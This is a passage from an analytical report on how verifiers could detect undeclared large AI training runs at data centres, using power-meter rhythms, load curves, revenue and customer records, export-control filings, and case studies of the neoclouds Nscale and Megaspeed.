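Some of the simplifications help the detector and others hinder it. The simulated inference fluctuates like a single serving system, but the simulation by Wilkins and colleagues suggests that a site with many independent servers would have a smoother load, which would make training easier to distinguish. However, the main test assumes that the site's power equipment passes the cadence on to the meter unchanged. When the researchers simulated equipment that removed at least 90% of the variation around 1.0–1.2 Hz, detection fell to 45–63%.

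A single alarm would also mean little at a constantly monitored site. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three alarms per day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a running score that combines all the periods, and it wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 simulated days at honest sites.

Even when operators disguised their training, at least 87% of simulated runs were caught within a day. In small-scale tests, the most effective disguises required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model.

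### Innocent causes of a training-like rhythm

The detector responds to any regular cycle in the power. Batch inference is probably the most important innocent cause of such a cycle. The operator processes a large set of prompts without a user waiting for each answer, for example to classify a company's archive or to test a model. The servers may repeat similar calculations in step, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that this can produce a cycle like that of training. They give the same warning about groups of servers that do nothing but process prompts under sustained load.

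Other repetitive computing can have the same effect. The researchers simulated a non-AI program with a training-like cycle, chatbot requests that arrived in regular waves, and a power controller that switched back and forth. They tested three classifiers that used several features of each record and had perfectly separated ordinary training from ordinary inference. All three classified every one of these loads as training.

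This result shows that the readings cannot distinguish such loads from training, but it doesn't show how often real sites run them. Kimpson and colleagues, for instance, built the non-AI program by slightly altering their model of training, which is why it resembled training. Real chatbot users are also unlikely to send requests in waves every 1.1 seconds, as the simulated users did.

The chips' power controllers are a more realistic problem, at least at small sites. On a single Nvidia A100, the researchers measured a 0.31–0.45 Hz cycle from the card's own power management. Controllers on separate cards should not be synchronized, so their combined swing should grow only with the square root of the number of cards. At a 100 MW site with 71,000 H100s, independent controllers would produce about 270 times the swing of one card, while synchronized training would produce 71,000 times. At 1 MW,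 the figures are 27 and 710, so controllers would be easier to confuse with a training run.

Some oscillations are unrelated to the computing. Mughees and colleagues report that Dominion Energy, the utility in Northern Virginia, traced a steady oscillation of about 14.7 Hz to one data-centre campus. Power converters can cause such oscillations when they interact with a weak grid. This frequency is more than ten times a typical training cadence, so a verifier should not treat such a report as evidence of training.

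An alarm is much weaker evidence of training when innocent causes are common. If the detector caught 96% of training sites and raised false alarms at 1% of the others, one alarm would raise a verifier's estimate of the probability of training from 20% to 96%. If 20 in 100 honest sites ran something that always triggered the detector, the same alarm would raise the estimate only to 54%. Nobody has published the true proportion of such sites.

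A verifier can reduce the uncertainty by learning in advance which periodic patterns are normal for a site's load. Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the frequencies their own instruments produce and discard signals that match. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a similar list for each facility, although making one would require access to its hardware.

### Innocent causes of a flat load

Large training runs can also lack a visible rhythm, because data-centre engineers have reasons to remove the power swings, which are a nuisance to grid operators. Batteries and other storage can charge while the chips wait and discharge while they calculate, which steadies the load on the grid. Mughees and colleagues describe several such buffers between the grid and the chips, including storage in the racks and in the uninterruptible power supplies that protect a site during an outage.

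Data centers may also have to smooth their loads as a condition of connecting to the grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists software, GPU settings and energy storage in the racks as ways to smooth a training load, and describes connection requirements that limit how much the load may oscillate. A developer that trains openly and follows its utility's rules could therefore have a nearly flat load.

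A verifier should not treat smoothing equipment as suspicious for this reason, but the equipment makes a missing rhythm much weaker evidence that a site is not training. If the detector missed only 4% of training runs, five minutes without an alarm would lower the estimated probability of training from 20% to about 1%. If 30% of training sites also had equipment that hid the rhythm completely, the probability would fall only to about 8%.

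Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter between the storage and the accelerators would record the load before the storage smooths it. A meter on the storage would also work, since the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Storage inside the racks is harder to deal with because the meter has to be closer to the chips.

### What a day of readings shows

Utility data becomes useful over longer periods. A chatbot's load depends on when people use it, because they expect prompt replies. Mughees and colleagues therefore expect daily and weekly cycles at inference sites, while a large training job draws roughly the same power at noon and at midnight.

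Wilkins and colleagues based their simulation of 240 servers on a day of real requests to a Microsoft coding service. The site's load peaked at 0.75 MW in the afternoon and dropped towards its idle level overnight. It averaged 0.63 MW, giving a peak-to-average ratio of 1.19. The load did not follow the number of requests exactly, partly because requests queued during busy periods.

Even a genuine service can have a much flatter curve if its users are spread across Asia, Europe and the Americas, because one region's evening coincides with another's morning. Operators also have a strong incentive to fill the quiet hours, since the chips cost nearly as much when they are idle. Batch inference suits those hours because nobody needs the answers at once, but experiments and small training jobs suit them too. A verifier who sees a flat daily load at a declared chatbot site therefore has good reason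 to ask what runs at night.

The study by Vercellino and colleagues at the National Laboratory of the Rockies suggests how much a daily load curve can reveal. They used their H100 measurements to simulate a year of power demand at two sites, in one-minute steps. The first was a 10 MW shared data centre where tenants ran training and fine-tuning jobs. The timing and mix of jobs came mainly from records of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops AI models. The second was a 1 MW site that served two kinds of chatbot request, with timing based on Microsoft's records. Both power figures exclude cooling.

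They set the average utilization, defined here as the share of servers in use, at four levels and calculated the resulting power.

| Average utilization | Shared site, average power | Shared site, peak-to-average ratio | Inference site, average power | Inference site, peak-to-average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.38 MW | 2.56 | 0.26 MW | 1.79 |
| 40% | 3.56 MW | 2.06 | 0.39 MW | 2.04 |
| 60% | 4.74 MW | 1.54 | 0.53 MW | 1.52 |
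| 80% | 5.91 MW | 1.24 | 0.66 MW | 1.21 |

At 40% and above, the ratios for the two sites differ by no more than 0.03. A verifier who calculated only the peak-to-average ratio would learn how busy the servers were but almost nothing about whether they were training. The daily curves were also similar, because people start training jobs during their working day. Job submissions at the shared site rose after 8 a.m. and peaked after 4 p.m., while requests at the inference site rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m.

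The two sites performed differently under heavy load, however. At 80% utilization, three-quarters of the jobs at the shared site had to queue, for about six and a half hours on average, which researchers may tolerate. The inference site could not process about 15% of its requests. Vercellino and colleagues conclude that real inference sites will probably run at lower average utilization to avoid poor service. If a chatbot site is saturated day and night, its operator should be able to show a supply of batch work or a large number of users whose requests it turned away.

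This study is a better guide to a GPU marketplace or an on-demand cloud than to a frontier training site. The largest job that Vercellino and colleagues measured used 64 GPUs, and they simulated the load from thousands of such jobs per day. There is no reason the load from a single run on tens of thousands of GPUs would follow working hours.

An hourly load curve is most useful when the verifier also has the operator's request records. Load and requests should rise and fall together, allowing for queues and batch work. A verifier can check this with ordinary utility data, and an operator that invented users would have to make their requests fit months of power readings.

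### How close to its limit does the site run?

Another older measure is power headroom, the gap between the highest power equipment draws and the most it is allowed or designed to draw. Vercellino and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Patel and colleagues measured about 3% headroom for language-model training in cloud data centres and about 21% for inference. Training chips peak together, while inference servers peak at different times. For a site with a 100 MW limit, these figures suggest peaks of about 97 MW for training and 79 MW for inference.

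Later results suggest that headroom is a weak test. In the Rockies simulation, the shared site full of training jobs never drew more than about 73% of its rated power, while the inference site reached 80%, the reverse of the earlier order. The measured training jobs did not push the chips to their limits. Vercellino and colleagues describe another experiment in which a server with eight H100s peaked 18% below its rated power while training a language model.

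Operators can also use up the headroom by adding servers. Patel and colleagues proposed a system that lets an inference cluster run about 30% more servers on the same power supply by slowing the chips on the rare occasions when too many are busy. That would raise the 79 MW peak to the 100 MW limit, and the difference between serving and training would disappear.

The Rockies result is still a useful warning about rated power. A verifier who saw a site draw 73% of its rating might conclude that a quarter of the servers were idle, when all of them could be running jobs.

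### What weeks of readings add

Training a large model takes much longer than most other computing jobs. Mughees and colleagues describe large runs that use thousands of accelerators at or near their rated power for several days to several months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy a 100 MW site of H100s for about seven weeks, and apart from short interruptions the site's load should not fall at weekends or on public holidays.

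A chatbot service's load should follow a weekly cycle unless batch work fills the gaps. In the Rockies simulation, the inference site was busiest from Monday to Friday. A chatbot service's load should also grow with the number of users, or change when the operator introduces a new model, and the operator can usually document both.

A plateau is harder to explain at a render farm. At 18 GWh per film, a 100 MW farm would finish an expensive animated feature in about seven and a half days, so a seven-week plateau would require about six such films in a row. An ordinary farm's load should follow the studio's deadlines, although the load would be smoother at a commercial farm with many small customers.

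GPU rental can produce almost any load pattern. At a marketplace host or an on-demand cloud, renters come and go, so the load should change in many small steps. When a neocloud leases a whole building to one customer for five years, the load depends on what that customer does, and a plateau of several months is consistent with both an honest rental declaration and a frontier training run.

How abruptly a plateau starts and ends can be more informative than how long it lasts. A single job that uses the whole site can start within minutes and stop in seconds, while hundreds of unrelated customers would not all start or stop at once. A sudden fall followed by a quick recovery therefore suggests that the accelerators are working on the same task.

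Grid faults can cause sudden falls too. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia led data centres to switch to their backup supplies, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. A similar fault in July 2026 removed more than 3,000 MW. The servers may have kept working, but a utility meter would record a sudden drop in demand. A verifier can test this explanation by checking whether neighbouring sites dropped at the same moment.

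### What each declared use predicts

The table shows the load pattern to expect from each declared use and, for comparison, from a large training run, assuming no equipment smooths the load before the meter.

| Use | Over seconds | Over a day | Over weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Clear rhythm near 1 Hz | Flat, with brief dips | Long plateau that starts and ends suddenly |
| GPU marketplace or on-demand cloud | Many small rhythms that partly cancel | Mild rise in working hours | Frequent small steps as renters change |
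| Neocloud with one large tenant | Depends on the tenant, with a clear rhythm if it trains | Flat if the tenant trains, daily cycle if it serves users | Steady for as long as the tenant's work lasts |
| Render farm | Irregular, with no shared rhythm | Previews by day and long jobs overnight | Rises before deadlines and falls after delivery |
| Chatbot with live users | Irregular variation without a steady frequency | Follows users' waking hours | Weekly cycle, and growth with the number of users |
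| Batch inference | Irregular, or a rhythm like that of training | Flat, or busiest at night | Steady while there is a supply of work |

A clear cadence is much stronger evidence against a declaration of film rendering or live chatbot serving than against one of GPU rental, since a rental customer may well be training a model. At a rental site, the cadence is mainly a reason for the verifier to find out which customer is responsible and how many accelerators it has.

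The three time scales do not provide independent evidence. Suppose a declared chatbot site has a steady rhythm, a flat daily curve and no weekend dip. A large training run would explain all three, but so would a large contract for batch inference. A verifier who multiplied the likelihood ratios as if the observations were independent would become far too confident. It would be better to ask the operator for the batch customers' records and check whether their jobs ran during the hours when the rhythm appeared.

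## What should the customer records of a real service show?

Power readings can suggest that a site runs batch jobs at night, but only business records can show whose jobs they are. A genuine service keeps such records anyway, because it has to bill customers, pay taxes and handle complaints. A verifier can compare these records with the load, most simply by comparing revenue with power use.

### How much money should a site earn?

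Suppose a rental cloud has a 100 MW site of H100s, rents out 80% of them at any time and charges $2.50 per chip per hour:

- 71,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 80% ≈ 498 million chip-hours per year
- 498 million × $2.50 ≈ $1.24 billion per year, or $12.4 million per MW

The $2.50 price is an assumption, and real prices move quickly. Rental prices for CoreWeave's older chips rose 30–50% in a single quarter of 2026. A chip that rents for $2.50 after such a rise would have rented for $1.67–1.92 before it. Large customers with long contracts also tend to pay less per chip than customers who rent by the hour. IREN's agreement with Microsoft, $9.7 billion over five years for about 200 MW of computing capacity, comes to $9.7 million per MW per year. Including power for cooling and losses, at Epoch AI's factors of 1.2 to 1.4, reduces this to $7–8 million per MW of total power, which is the figure to compare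 with a utility bill.

| Site | Yearly revenue, hourly rental at $2.50 and 80% occupancy | Yearly revenue at the IREN contract's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | $12 million | $7–8 million |
| 10 MW | $124 million | $70–80 million |
| 100 MW | $1.2 billion | $700–800 million |
| 1 GW | $12 billion | $7–8 billion |

The verifier can also work backwards from revenue to the number of megawatts it explains. If the operator of a busy 100 MW site can show only $300 million of rental income for a year, that income explains 24 MW at the hourly rate or about 43 MW at the cheaper contract rate. Even at the contract rate, 57 MW remain unexplained, enough to run about 41,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 weeks. A better price estimate would change the size of the gap but not eliminate it.

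If an operator blames low revenue on a lack of customers, the site's load should also be low, because idle chips use less electricity. In the earlier weak-market example, customers rent half the chips at a 100 MW site and keep them busy 60% of the time, and idle chips draw 30% of full power. The site then averages about 51 MW and still earns about $780 million a year at $2.50 per chip-hour. Low revenue combined with a load of 90 MW is much harder to explain by weak demand.

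An operator writes its own invoices, so they prove little about revenue until the verifier compares them with bank receipts or with the customers' accounts, where the same payments should appear as costs. Tax filings are useful because reporting invented revenue can cost the operator money. Audited accounts are better still, but they usually cover a whole company, and a verifier needs figures for one site.

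### Innocent reasons for a gap

New sites use power before they earn anything, typically for up to about two months at CoreWeave. Two months without revenue would cut the 100 MW site's first-year total from $1.24 billion to about $1.04 billion. Start-up can explain a revenue gap of a sixth, or perhaps a quarter if there are delays, but not three-quarters.

A customer with a prepaid contract may pay a large sum in advance, which the operator then counts as revenue month by month as it provides the service. A verifier who looks only at bank receipts would see too much money for the load in one year and too little in the next. The verifier can avoid this problem by comparing the load with the chip-hours the operator delivered.

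Take-or-pay contracts can cause the opposite gap, where revenue is high and the load is low because a tenant pays for chips it barely uses, and this gap is not evidence of hidden training.

A cloud company may also use some of its chips for its own products, which produces no invoices. This is innocent if the operator discloses it, but it changes the declaration, because that share is then internal use. Internal use above 10 MW is hard to justify unless the company develops AI.

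Operators that do not own the chips in their buildings, such as landlords that lease out halls or companies that run software on a customer's GPUs, earn far less per megawatt than companies that rent out accelerators. A company may also book a site's revenue through a subsidiary in another country. The contracts should show either arrangement.

Revenue is a weaker test for a chatbot service, because a young company can give its product away and lose money for years. Somebody still has to pay for the accelerators, so the verifier can look for the investors, loans or parent company funding them.

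### What each business's records should contain

The table sets out what each declared use should produce. The entries are expectations based on how each business works, not measured averages.

| Declared use | Customers and jobs | Contracts, payments and support | Records that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace host | Many unrelated renters, mostly with one to eight GPUs for hours or days | Payments through the platform, which has its own log of every rental | One tenant related to the owner holds nearly all the machines for months |
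| On-demand cloud | Hundreds or thousands of customers and a wide range of job sizes | Card payments, monthly bills and a steady stream of support requests | Few small jobs, hardly any new customers and no support staff |
| Neocloud | A few large tenants that keep their clusters for years | Long signed contracts, and engineers in regular contact with the tenants | No contract behind a large load, or a tenant that could not afford the rent |
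| Render farm | Studios with named projects and jobs made up of independent frames | Invoices for each project and messages about deadlines | Jobs that keep thousands of chips working together for weeks |
| Chatbot service | Many users with short requests, or businesses that send requests through software | Subscriptions, bills for tokens and complaints from users | Nearly all requests come from the operator's own staff or systems |

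The number of rentals should grow with the size of the site. If an on-demand cloud rents out eight-GPU servers for an average of three days, a 1 MW site at 80% occupancy would record about 8,800 rentals per year, a 10 MW site about 87,000 and a 100 MW site about 870,000. The real average could be several times longer or shorter, but a 10 MW on-demand cloud with 50 rentals in its records would still be very odd. Even if one rental in a hundred led to a support request, the 10 MW site would receive about 870 requests per year.

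Counting jobs can mislead, however, because the smallest jobs are usually the most numerous. Suppose a site's log contains 1,000 rentals of eight GPUs for ten hours and one rental of 10,000 GPUs for 30 days. The small rentals make up 99.9% of the rentals but only about 1% of the chip-hours. A verifier should ask what share of the chip-hours went to each size and length of job, since the chip-hours account for the electricity.

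Counting customers has the same weakness. A site with one tenant on 67% of the chips and 33 tenants on 1% each has 34 customers, but a common measure of concentration gives a better picture:

effective number of tenants = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of the tenants' shares)

Here the result is about 2.2. Ten equal tenants would give exactly 10.

The calculation is valid only if the tenants are independent of each other and of the operator. A verifier can check who owns and manages each tenant, which bank account its bills are paid from, and whether it has its own staff and products. The verifier can also check whether each tenant could afford its rent. At the IREN rate, a tenant using 50 MW would owe about $350–400 million per year, so a company with ten employees and no known investors would have to explain where the money came from.

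Job records should also match the site's metered electricity use. When a customer starts a job on 512 H100s, the site's load should rise by up to 0.7 MW at about that time, then fall when the job ends. An operator who invented customers would also have to fake matching payments and support messages.

### Why one dominant tenant is normal for a neocloud

CoreWeave, IREN and Nebius all have Microsoft as a very large customer, and such concentration has practical causes. A developer that needs tens of thousands of accelerators on one interconnect has to take most of a building, which leaves little to rent to anybody else. The neocloud also has to buy the chips before it earns anything from them, and lenders are more willing to finance the purchase when a wealthy customer has already signed for several years.

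How strongly a customer record suggests training therefore depends on what the operator has declared. Suppose, using invented numbers for sites of 10 MW or more, that a single tenant holds over 80% of the chips for at least three months at 60% of sites with a very large training run, 40% of genuine neocloud sites and 1% of genuine marketplace hosts. A verifier who finds such a tenant should raise a 20% suspicion of training to 27% if the operator has declared a neocloud and to 94% if it has declared a marketplace. The 94% assumes that training is the only alternative to a genuine marketplace. The tenant might instead be serving chatbot users, but the marketplace declaration would be false or out of date in either case.

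If the operator has declared a neocloud, the verifier learns more from who the tenant is than from its share. A known company that has no ties to the operator and pays a market price is good evidence of a real rental business, but not of what the company does with the chips.

### What a provider can see of its tenants' work

A cloud provider knows a good deal about how much computing a customer does and much less about its purpose. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, build on earlier work by Heim and colleagues and divide the information into four levels:

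- The order: the number and type of accelerators and how long the customer wants them. The provider needs this to reserve the machines.
- The cluster: network traffic between servers, data entering and leaving, and energy use. Providers already collect this to monitor their equipment.
- The server: how busy the accelerators and their memory are. Some providers collect this.
- The workload: the customer's code, data and training settings. Providers do not collect these, because doing so would violate the customer's privacy.

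The missing fourth level explains how CoreWeave's chief executive could say that the company does not necessarily know which of its computing is used for training. Special hardware could in principle confirm facts about a workload without revealing the code or data. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building this into accelerators and servers would take two to four years.

One proposed rule sorts jobs roughly, using only what providers can already see. The provider compares each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. If the customer declares training, or the job exceeds all three thresholds, the provider labels it training. Otherwise, a job that exceeds one or two is "potentially training", and a job below all three is not training.

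The thresholds are deliberately low. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ for a single job. They count the operations the chips could theoretically perform, so a customer could reach it by renting about 390 H100s for 30 days, for roughly $700,000. A 100 MW site could have about 145 customers of that size at once, and most of them would have no connection with frontier training. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider an unnecessary inspection less harmful than a missed training run.

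### Recognizing one training run across several accounts

A customer's training run may be larger than any single entry in a provider's records, because the customer can split the work across several jobs, accounts or cloud companies. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring when the aim is to avoid regulation, by analogy with splitting bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. In their method, the provider adds the entries back together. For each customer, it collects every job that could be training and looks at each period between the first job's start and the last job's end.

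| What the provider compares | What would suggest a single run | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, payment details and addresses | One parent company behind several accounts | Subsidiaries that rent separately |
| Timing and total operations of successive jobs | Jobs that follow each other and together exceed the legal limit | A long series of unrelated experiments |
| Combined operations per second | Enough speed for a frontier run within three or four years | A large service answering users |
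| Data exchanged between simultaneous jobs | Large transfers at regular intervals | Backups, or copies of a model for several regions |

A run of 10²⁶ operations over three to four years would need about 800 to 1,070 H100s running at their theoretical speed, which draw 1.1–1.5 MW. Any customer with more than that would go on the list for inspection. A 100 MW site could have at most about 90 such customers, and a typical neocloud site would have far fewer, so the list should be short enough for inspectors to work through.

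Groups of chips that train one model have to share their results, so they should exchange a large volume of data. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, each exchange would be 2 terabytes. Researchers have reduced the traffic about 500-fold in experiments with small models, on four groups of eight H100s. With one exchange per second, even a thousandfold reduction would leave an average of 2 gigabytes per second, or about 170 terabytes per day. That is 12 times the text that a 100 MW site serving short chatbot answers would send out.

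Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, and their arithmetic supports this for conventional training. They argue that an operator could disguise a run only by adding activity to it, so its measurements would stay above the thresholds. They concede that the method would fail if groups of chips could train a frontier model while exchanging almost no data, which nobody has shown to be possible at that scale. But they rely entirely on argument and did not test the method on cloud records. They note that the workload records providers have published are not representative of frontier training.

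Some of their assumptions also look dated. They expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of frontier training, but the number of companies with sites of 100 MW or more is growing quickly. They treat any training-like job that exchanges data with the outside as suspicious, although Google has openly trained models across several data centres.

The method's largest practical weakness is that it adds up jobs customer by customer, so the provider has to know which accounts belong together. Adding up jobs across providers also depends on companies reporting large jobs to each other or to a central body. Seferis and Fist suggest protecting privacy by using code numbers instead of customers' names. They think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the European Union and China would all have to take part.

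### Which rules make companies identify their customers?

Seferis and Fist write that cloud providers already have to verify names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses, but they cite no law for this. Billing data also may not reveal who owns the customer. US export controls have begun to fill that gap for one group of customers.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It applied at once, though the public can still comment on it. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the site will give a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is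 headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

The licence requirement starts above 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that this equals about 750 H100s. At 1.4 kW each, they would draw about 1 MW, cost $16 million per year to rent continuously at $2.50 per chip per hour, and need 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit is therefore far below a frontier training cluster, and a large site's operator has to know who owns tenants that use only about 1% of its power.

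The rule also counts capacity across buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them, count as one. The rule adds up capacity in the way Seferis and Fist propose, but within a single operator's network.

Even if a foreign data centre complied with the rules when its chips arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence if the site later starts to give restricted customers more than the permitted amount. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the buyer of this. Sites that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

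According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before the sale. The records are the most useful part of this for a verifier, because copies of the ownership checks may exist outside the data centre, where its operator cannot alter them.

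The rule is also relevant when a tenant passes its capacity to somebody else, because it covers indirect access. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists the questions a provider now has to answer, including who signed the contract, who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether there is an intermediary between them.

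Most of these records concern who the customer is and how much computing it gets, not what it uses the computing for, with two exceptions. First, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that a licence is also required when someone trains models that then go to restricted companies, so a provider may have to ask who will receive a model. Second, commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt if the company files a notice with BIS. By filing, the company in effect declares a use, which a verifier could test like any other declared use.

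A missing ownership file is only weak evidence so soon after the rule took effect, though it would be stronger evidence in a year. A site without US-controlled chips may have no reason to keep one. The rule may also change, since the comment period runs to 19 January 2027, and its legal basis is open to dispute. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) points out that BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and that BIS had supported a new law to give it that power.

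### Records of where the chips are

Other rules produce hardware records that help a verifier check how much computing a site could do. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except when the buyer or its parent is headquartered in the United States. Suppliers who use the exception must report every month on the buyer, its parent, the product, the quantity and the destination. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. A verifier could compare those two figures to see whether a site's load fits its declared hardware.

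An earlier US rule, from January 2026, covers licensed sales of less advanced AI chips to China. Its text in the Federal Register requires the buyer, as a condition of the licence, to use "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from reaching the chips remotely. A rental company in China that holds such chips should therefore have records of its users.

Eastland reported in December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that Nvidia itself will require neoclouds outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show US government auditors where the chips are. Such an audit could show that chips an operator counts as rented out at one site are somewhere else, but not who is using them. The requirement is also new, and Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly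 infeasible.

Congress may make some of this permanent. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the main export-control law to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled chips as well as shipments of them. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. The House text in the Congressional Record (2026) covers access by any foreign person if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

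The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is narrower. It applies only to governments, companies and people from a short list of countries, and only when use of the chips has already demonstrated a risk. Its powers would end after ten years. Its examples of risk include training models that help people make weapons of mass destruction or that evade human control. Enforcing it would require evidence of what a tenant trains, which ordinary customer records do not contain.

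Neither version would itself require cloud companies to identify their customers, since both give the Commerce Department the power to write rules. The bill will lapse unless this Congress passes it before ending in early January 2027. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies, is now due to become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

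## How were undisclosed customers of real rental clouds found?

Rental companies normally keep their customer records private, but outsiders have reconstructed parts of the records of Nscale, a British neocloud, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean one. Both cases arose from US export controls rather than a limit on training, and the published evidence does not show what the customers ran.

The cases are still useful for checking a declared GPU rental, because someone verifying a training limit would also have to find out who the tenants are, who owns them, and whether the chips on the operator's books are in the building. For Nscale and Megaspeed, most of the answers came from documents that companies prepared for lenders, regulators and customs offices.

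### Nscale and its Singapore customer

Nscale, founded in May 2024, filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 18 September 2026 for a share listing in New York. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, reports that the prospectus lists 2025 revenue of $33.0 million. Nscale warns investors in the prospectus that a few customers provide a substantial part of its revenue, but does not name the largest.

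A loan agreement that Nscale filed with a draft of its registration papers named an undisclosed customer. The $105 million loan, for which Macquarie Bank acted as agent, financed 2,304 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Nscale's data centre in Glomfjord, Norway. The agreement lists a cloud services contract between an Nscale company and Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. On 23 September the Financial Times reported that Spring was a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* puts Spring's payments at $24 million, or 73% of Nscale's revenue for the year.

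Neither the prospectus nor the loan agreement mentions ByteDance. The loan agreement is strong evidence that Spring was a customer, but the link between Spring and ByteDance, its parent company, depends on the newspaper's reporting.

*AI startup Nscale chases ByteDance deal and US$1.8 billion in debt* (Arroyo and Ford, April 2025) described a document in which Nscale told investors that it already had a small project running with ByteDance. Nscale also said it was finalizing a $2 billion contract for ByteDance to use 27,000 GB200 chips in Norway. ByteDance replied that the figure "significantly overstates the scale of any possible cooperation".

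The size of the contract greatly affects how long a training run would take. At the 196 kW per rack that Epoch AI assumes, 27,000 GB200 chips would draw about 73 MW and could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four weeks. The 2,304 chips that the loan financed would draw only 5–6 MW, based on EPRI's rule of thumb and a rated power of 1 kW per chip. At about the same speed per chip, they would need roughly 11 months to perform as many operations in the 8-bit format and almost two years at 16 bits. A verifier who relied on the investor document would have suspected a frontier-scale tenant, but the loan agreement shows a tenant that was borderline at most.

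According to the Financial Times, the arrangement was legal because US export controls did not yet stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, an operator in Nscale's position may now need a licence to continue.

Macquarie nevertheless set conditions because of Spring's link to ByteDance. Tom's Hardware reports that Nscale had to monitor how Spring used the chips and report any "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might break US controls. Nscale also had a third party investigate both Spring and ByteDance.

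The lender thus obtained a kind of monitoring that a verifier would want, but it is not fully reliable. Like other cloud providers, Nscale probably could not see its customer's code, so it might have struggled to recognize a forbidden use. Nscale also had little incentive to report the customer that provided most of its income.

### Does the revenue fit a genuine rental?

A verifier can use these figures to run the revenue test on a real company. If Spring paid $2.50 per chip per hour, 2,304 chips would earn $24 million in about 174 days. The parties first signed the loan agreement on 12 June 2025, about 200 days before the end of the year, so the revenue is roughly what a paying customer would have provided after that date. The B200 is faster than the H100 and normally rents for more, so Spring may have paid a higher rate and started a little later. A verifier would have no reason to think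 from these numbers that Nscale had invented the customer.

The 2026 figures do not fit the same contract. Dina cites Fortune's reading of the prospectus, according to which the largest customer provided 52% of the $140.6 million Nscale earned in the first half of the year, or about $73 million. Spread over 2,304 chips running for six months, that would be about $7.30 per chip per hour, nearly three times the price assumed above. Either Spring was renting many more chips by then or the largest customer was somebody else. The prospectus does not show which, so a verifier would have to ask Nscale for the other contracts.

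A later report suggests that Nscale's Chinese business was larger than the filings indicated. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* summarises a Financial Times article of 1 December 2026, which cited internal documents and people familiar with the deals. It reports that the deals cover at least 30 MW of capacity and are worth about $3 billion. Tencent has agreed to rent about 6,000 GB300 chips at a site in Indonesia that should open in early 2027. Boursorama's *Nscale sous surveillance pour ses contrats avec Tencent et ByteDance* says these chips would use nearly half of the site's first 24 MW. If GB300 chips are about as fast as the GB200 generation, Tencent's 6,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over four months.

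The totals in that report are uncertain. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to *Les accords conclus par Nscale en Chine dans le domaine de l'IA*, and the price looks high. Over five years, $3 billion for 30 MW comes to $20 million per MW per year, about twice the rate in IREN's contract with Microsoft. This could be because the contracts run for longer than five years, prices have risen, or the capacity is well above the 30 MW minimum.

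### Megaspeed and the question of where its chips were

Nscale's chips were where the company said they were, as far as anyone has reported. Investigators questioned both who used Megaspeed's chips and where those chips were.

According to Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation. It later spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. A New York Times article made the US investigation of Megaspeed widely known in October 2025. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reproduces the article.

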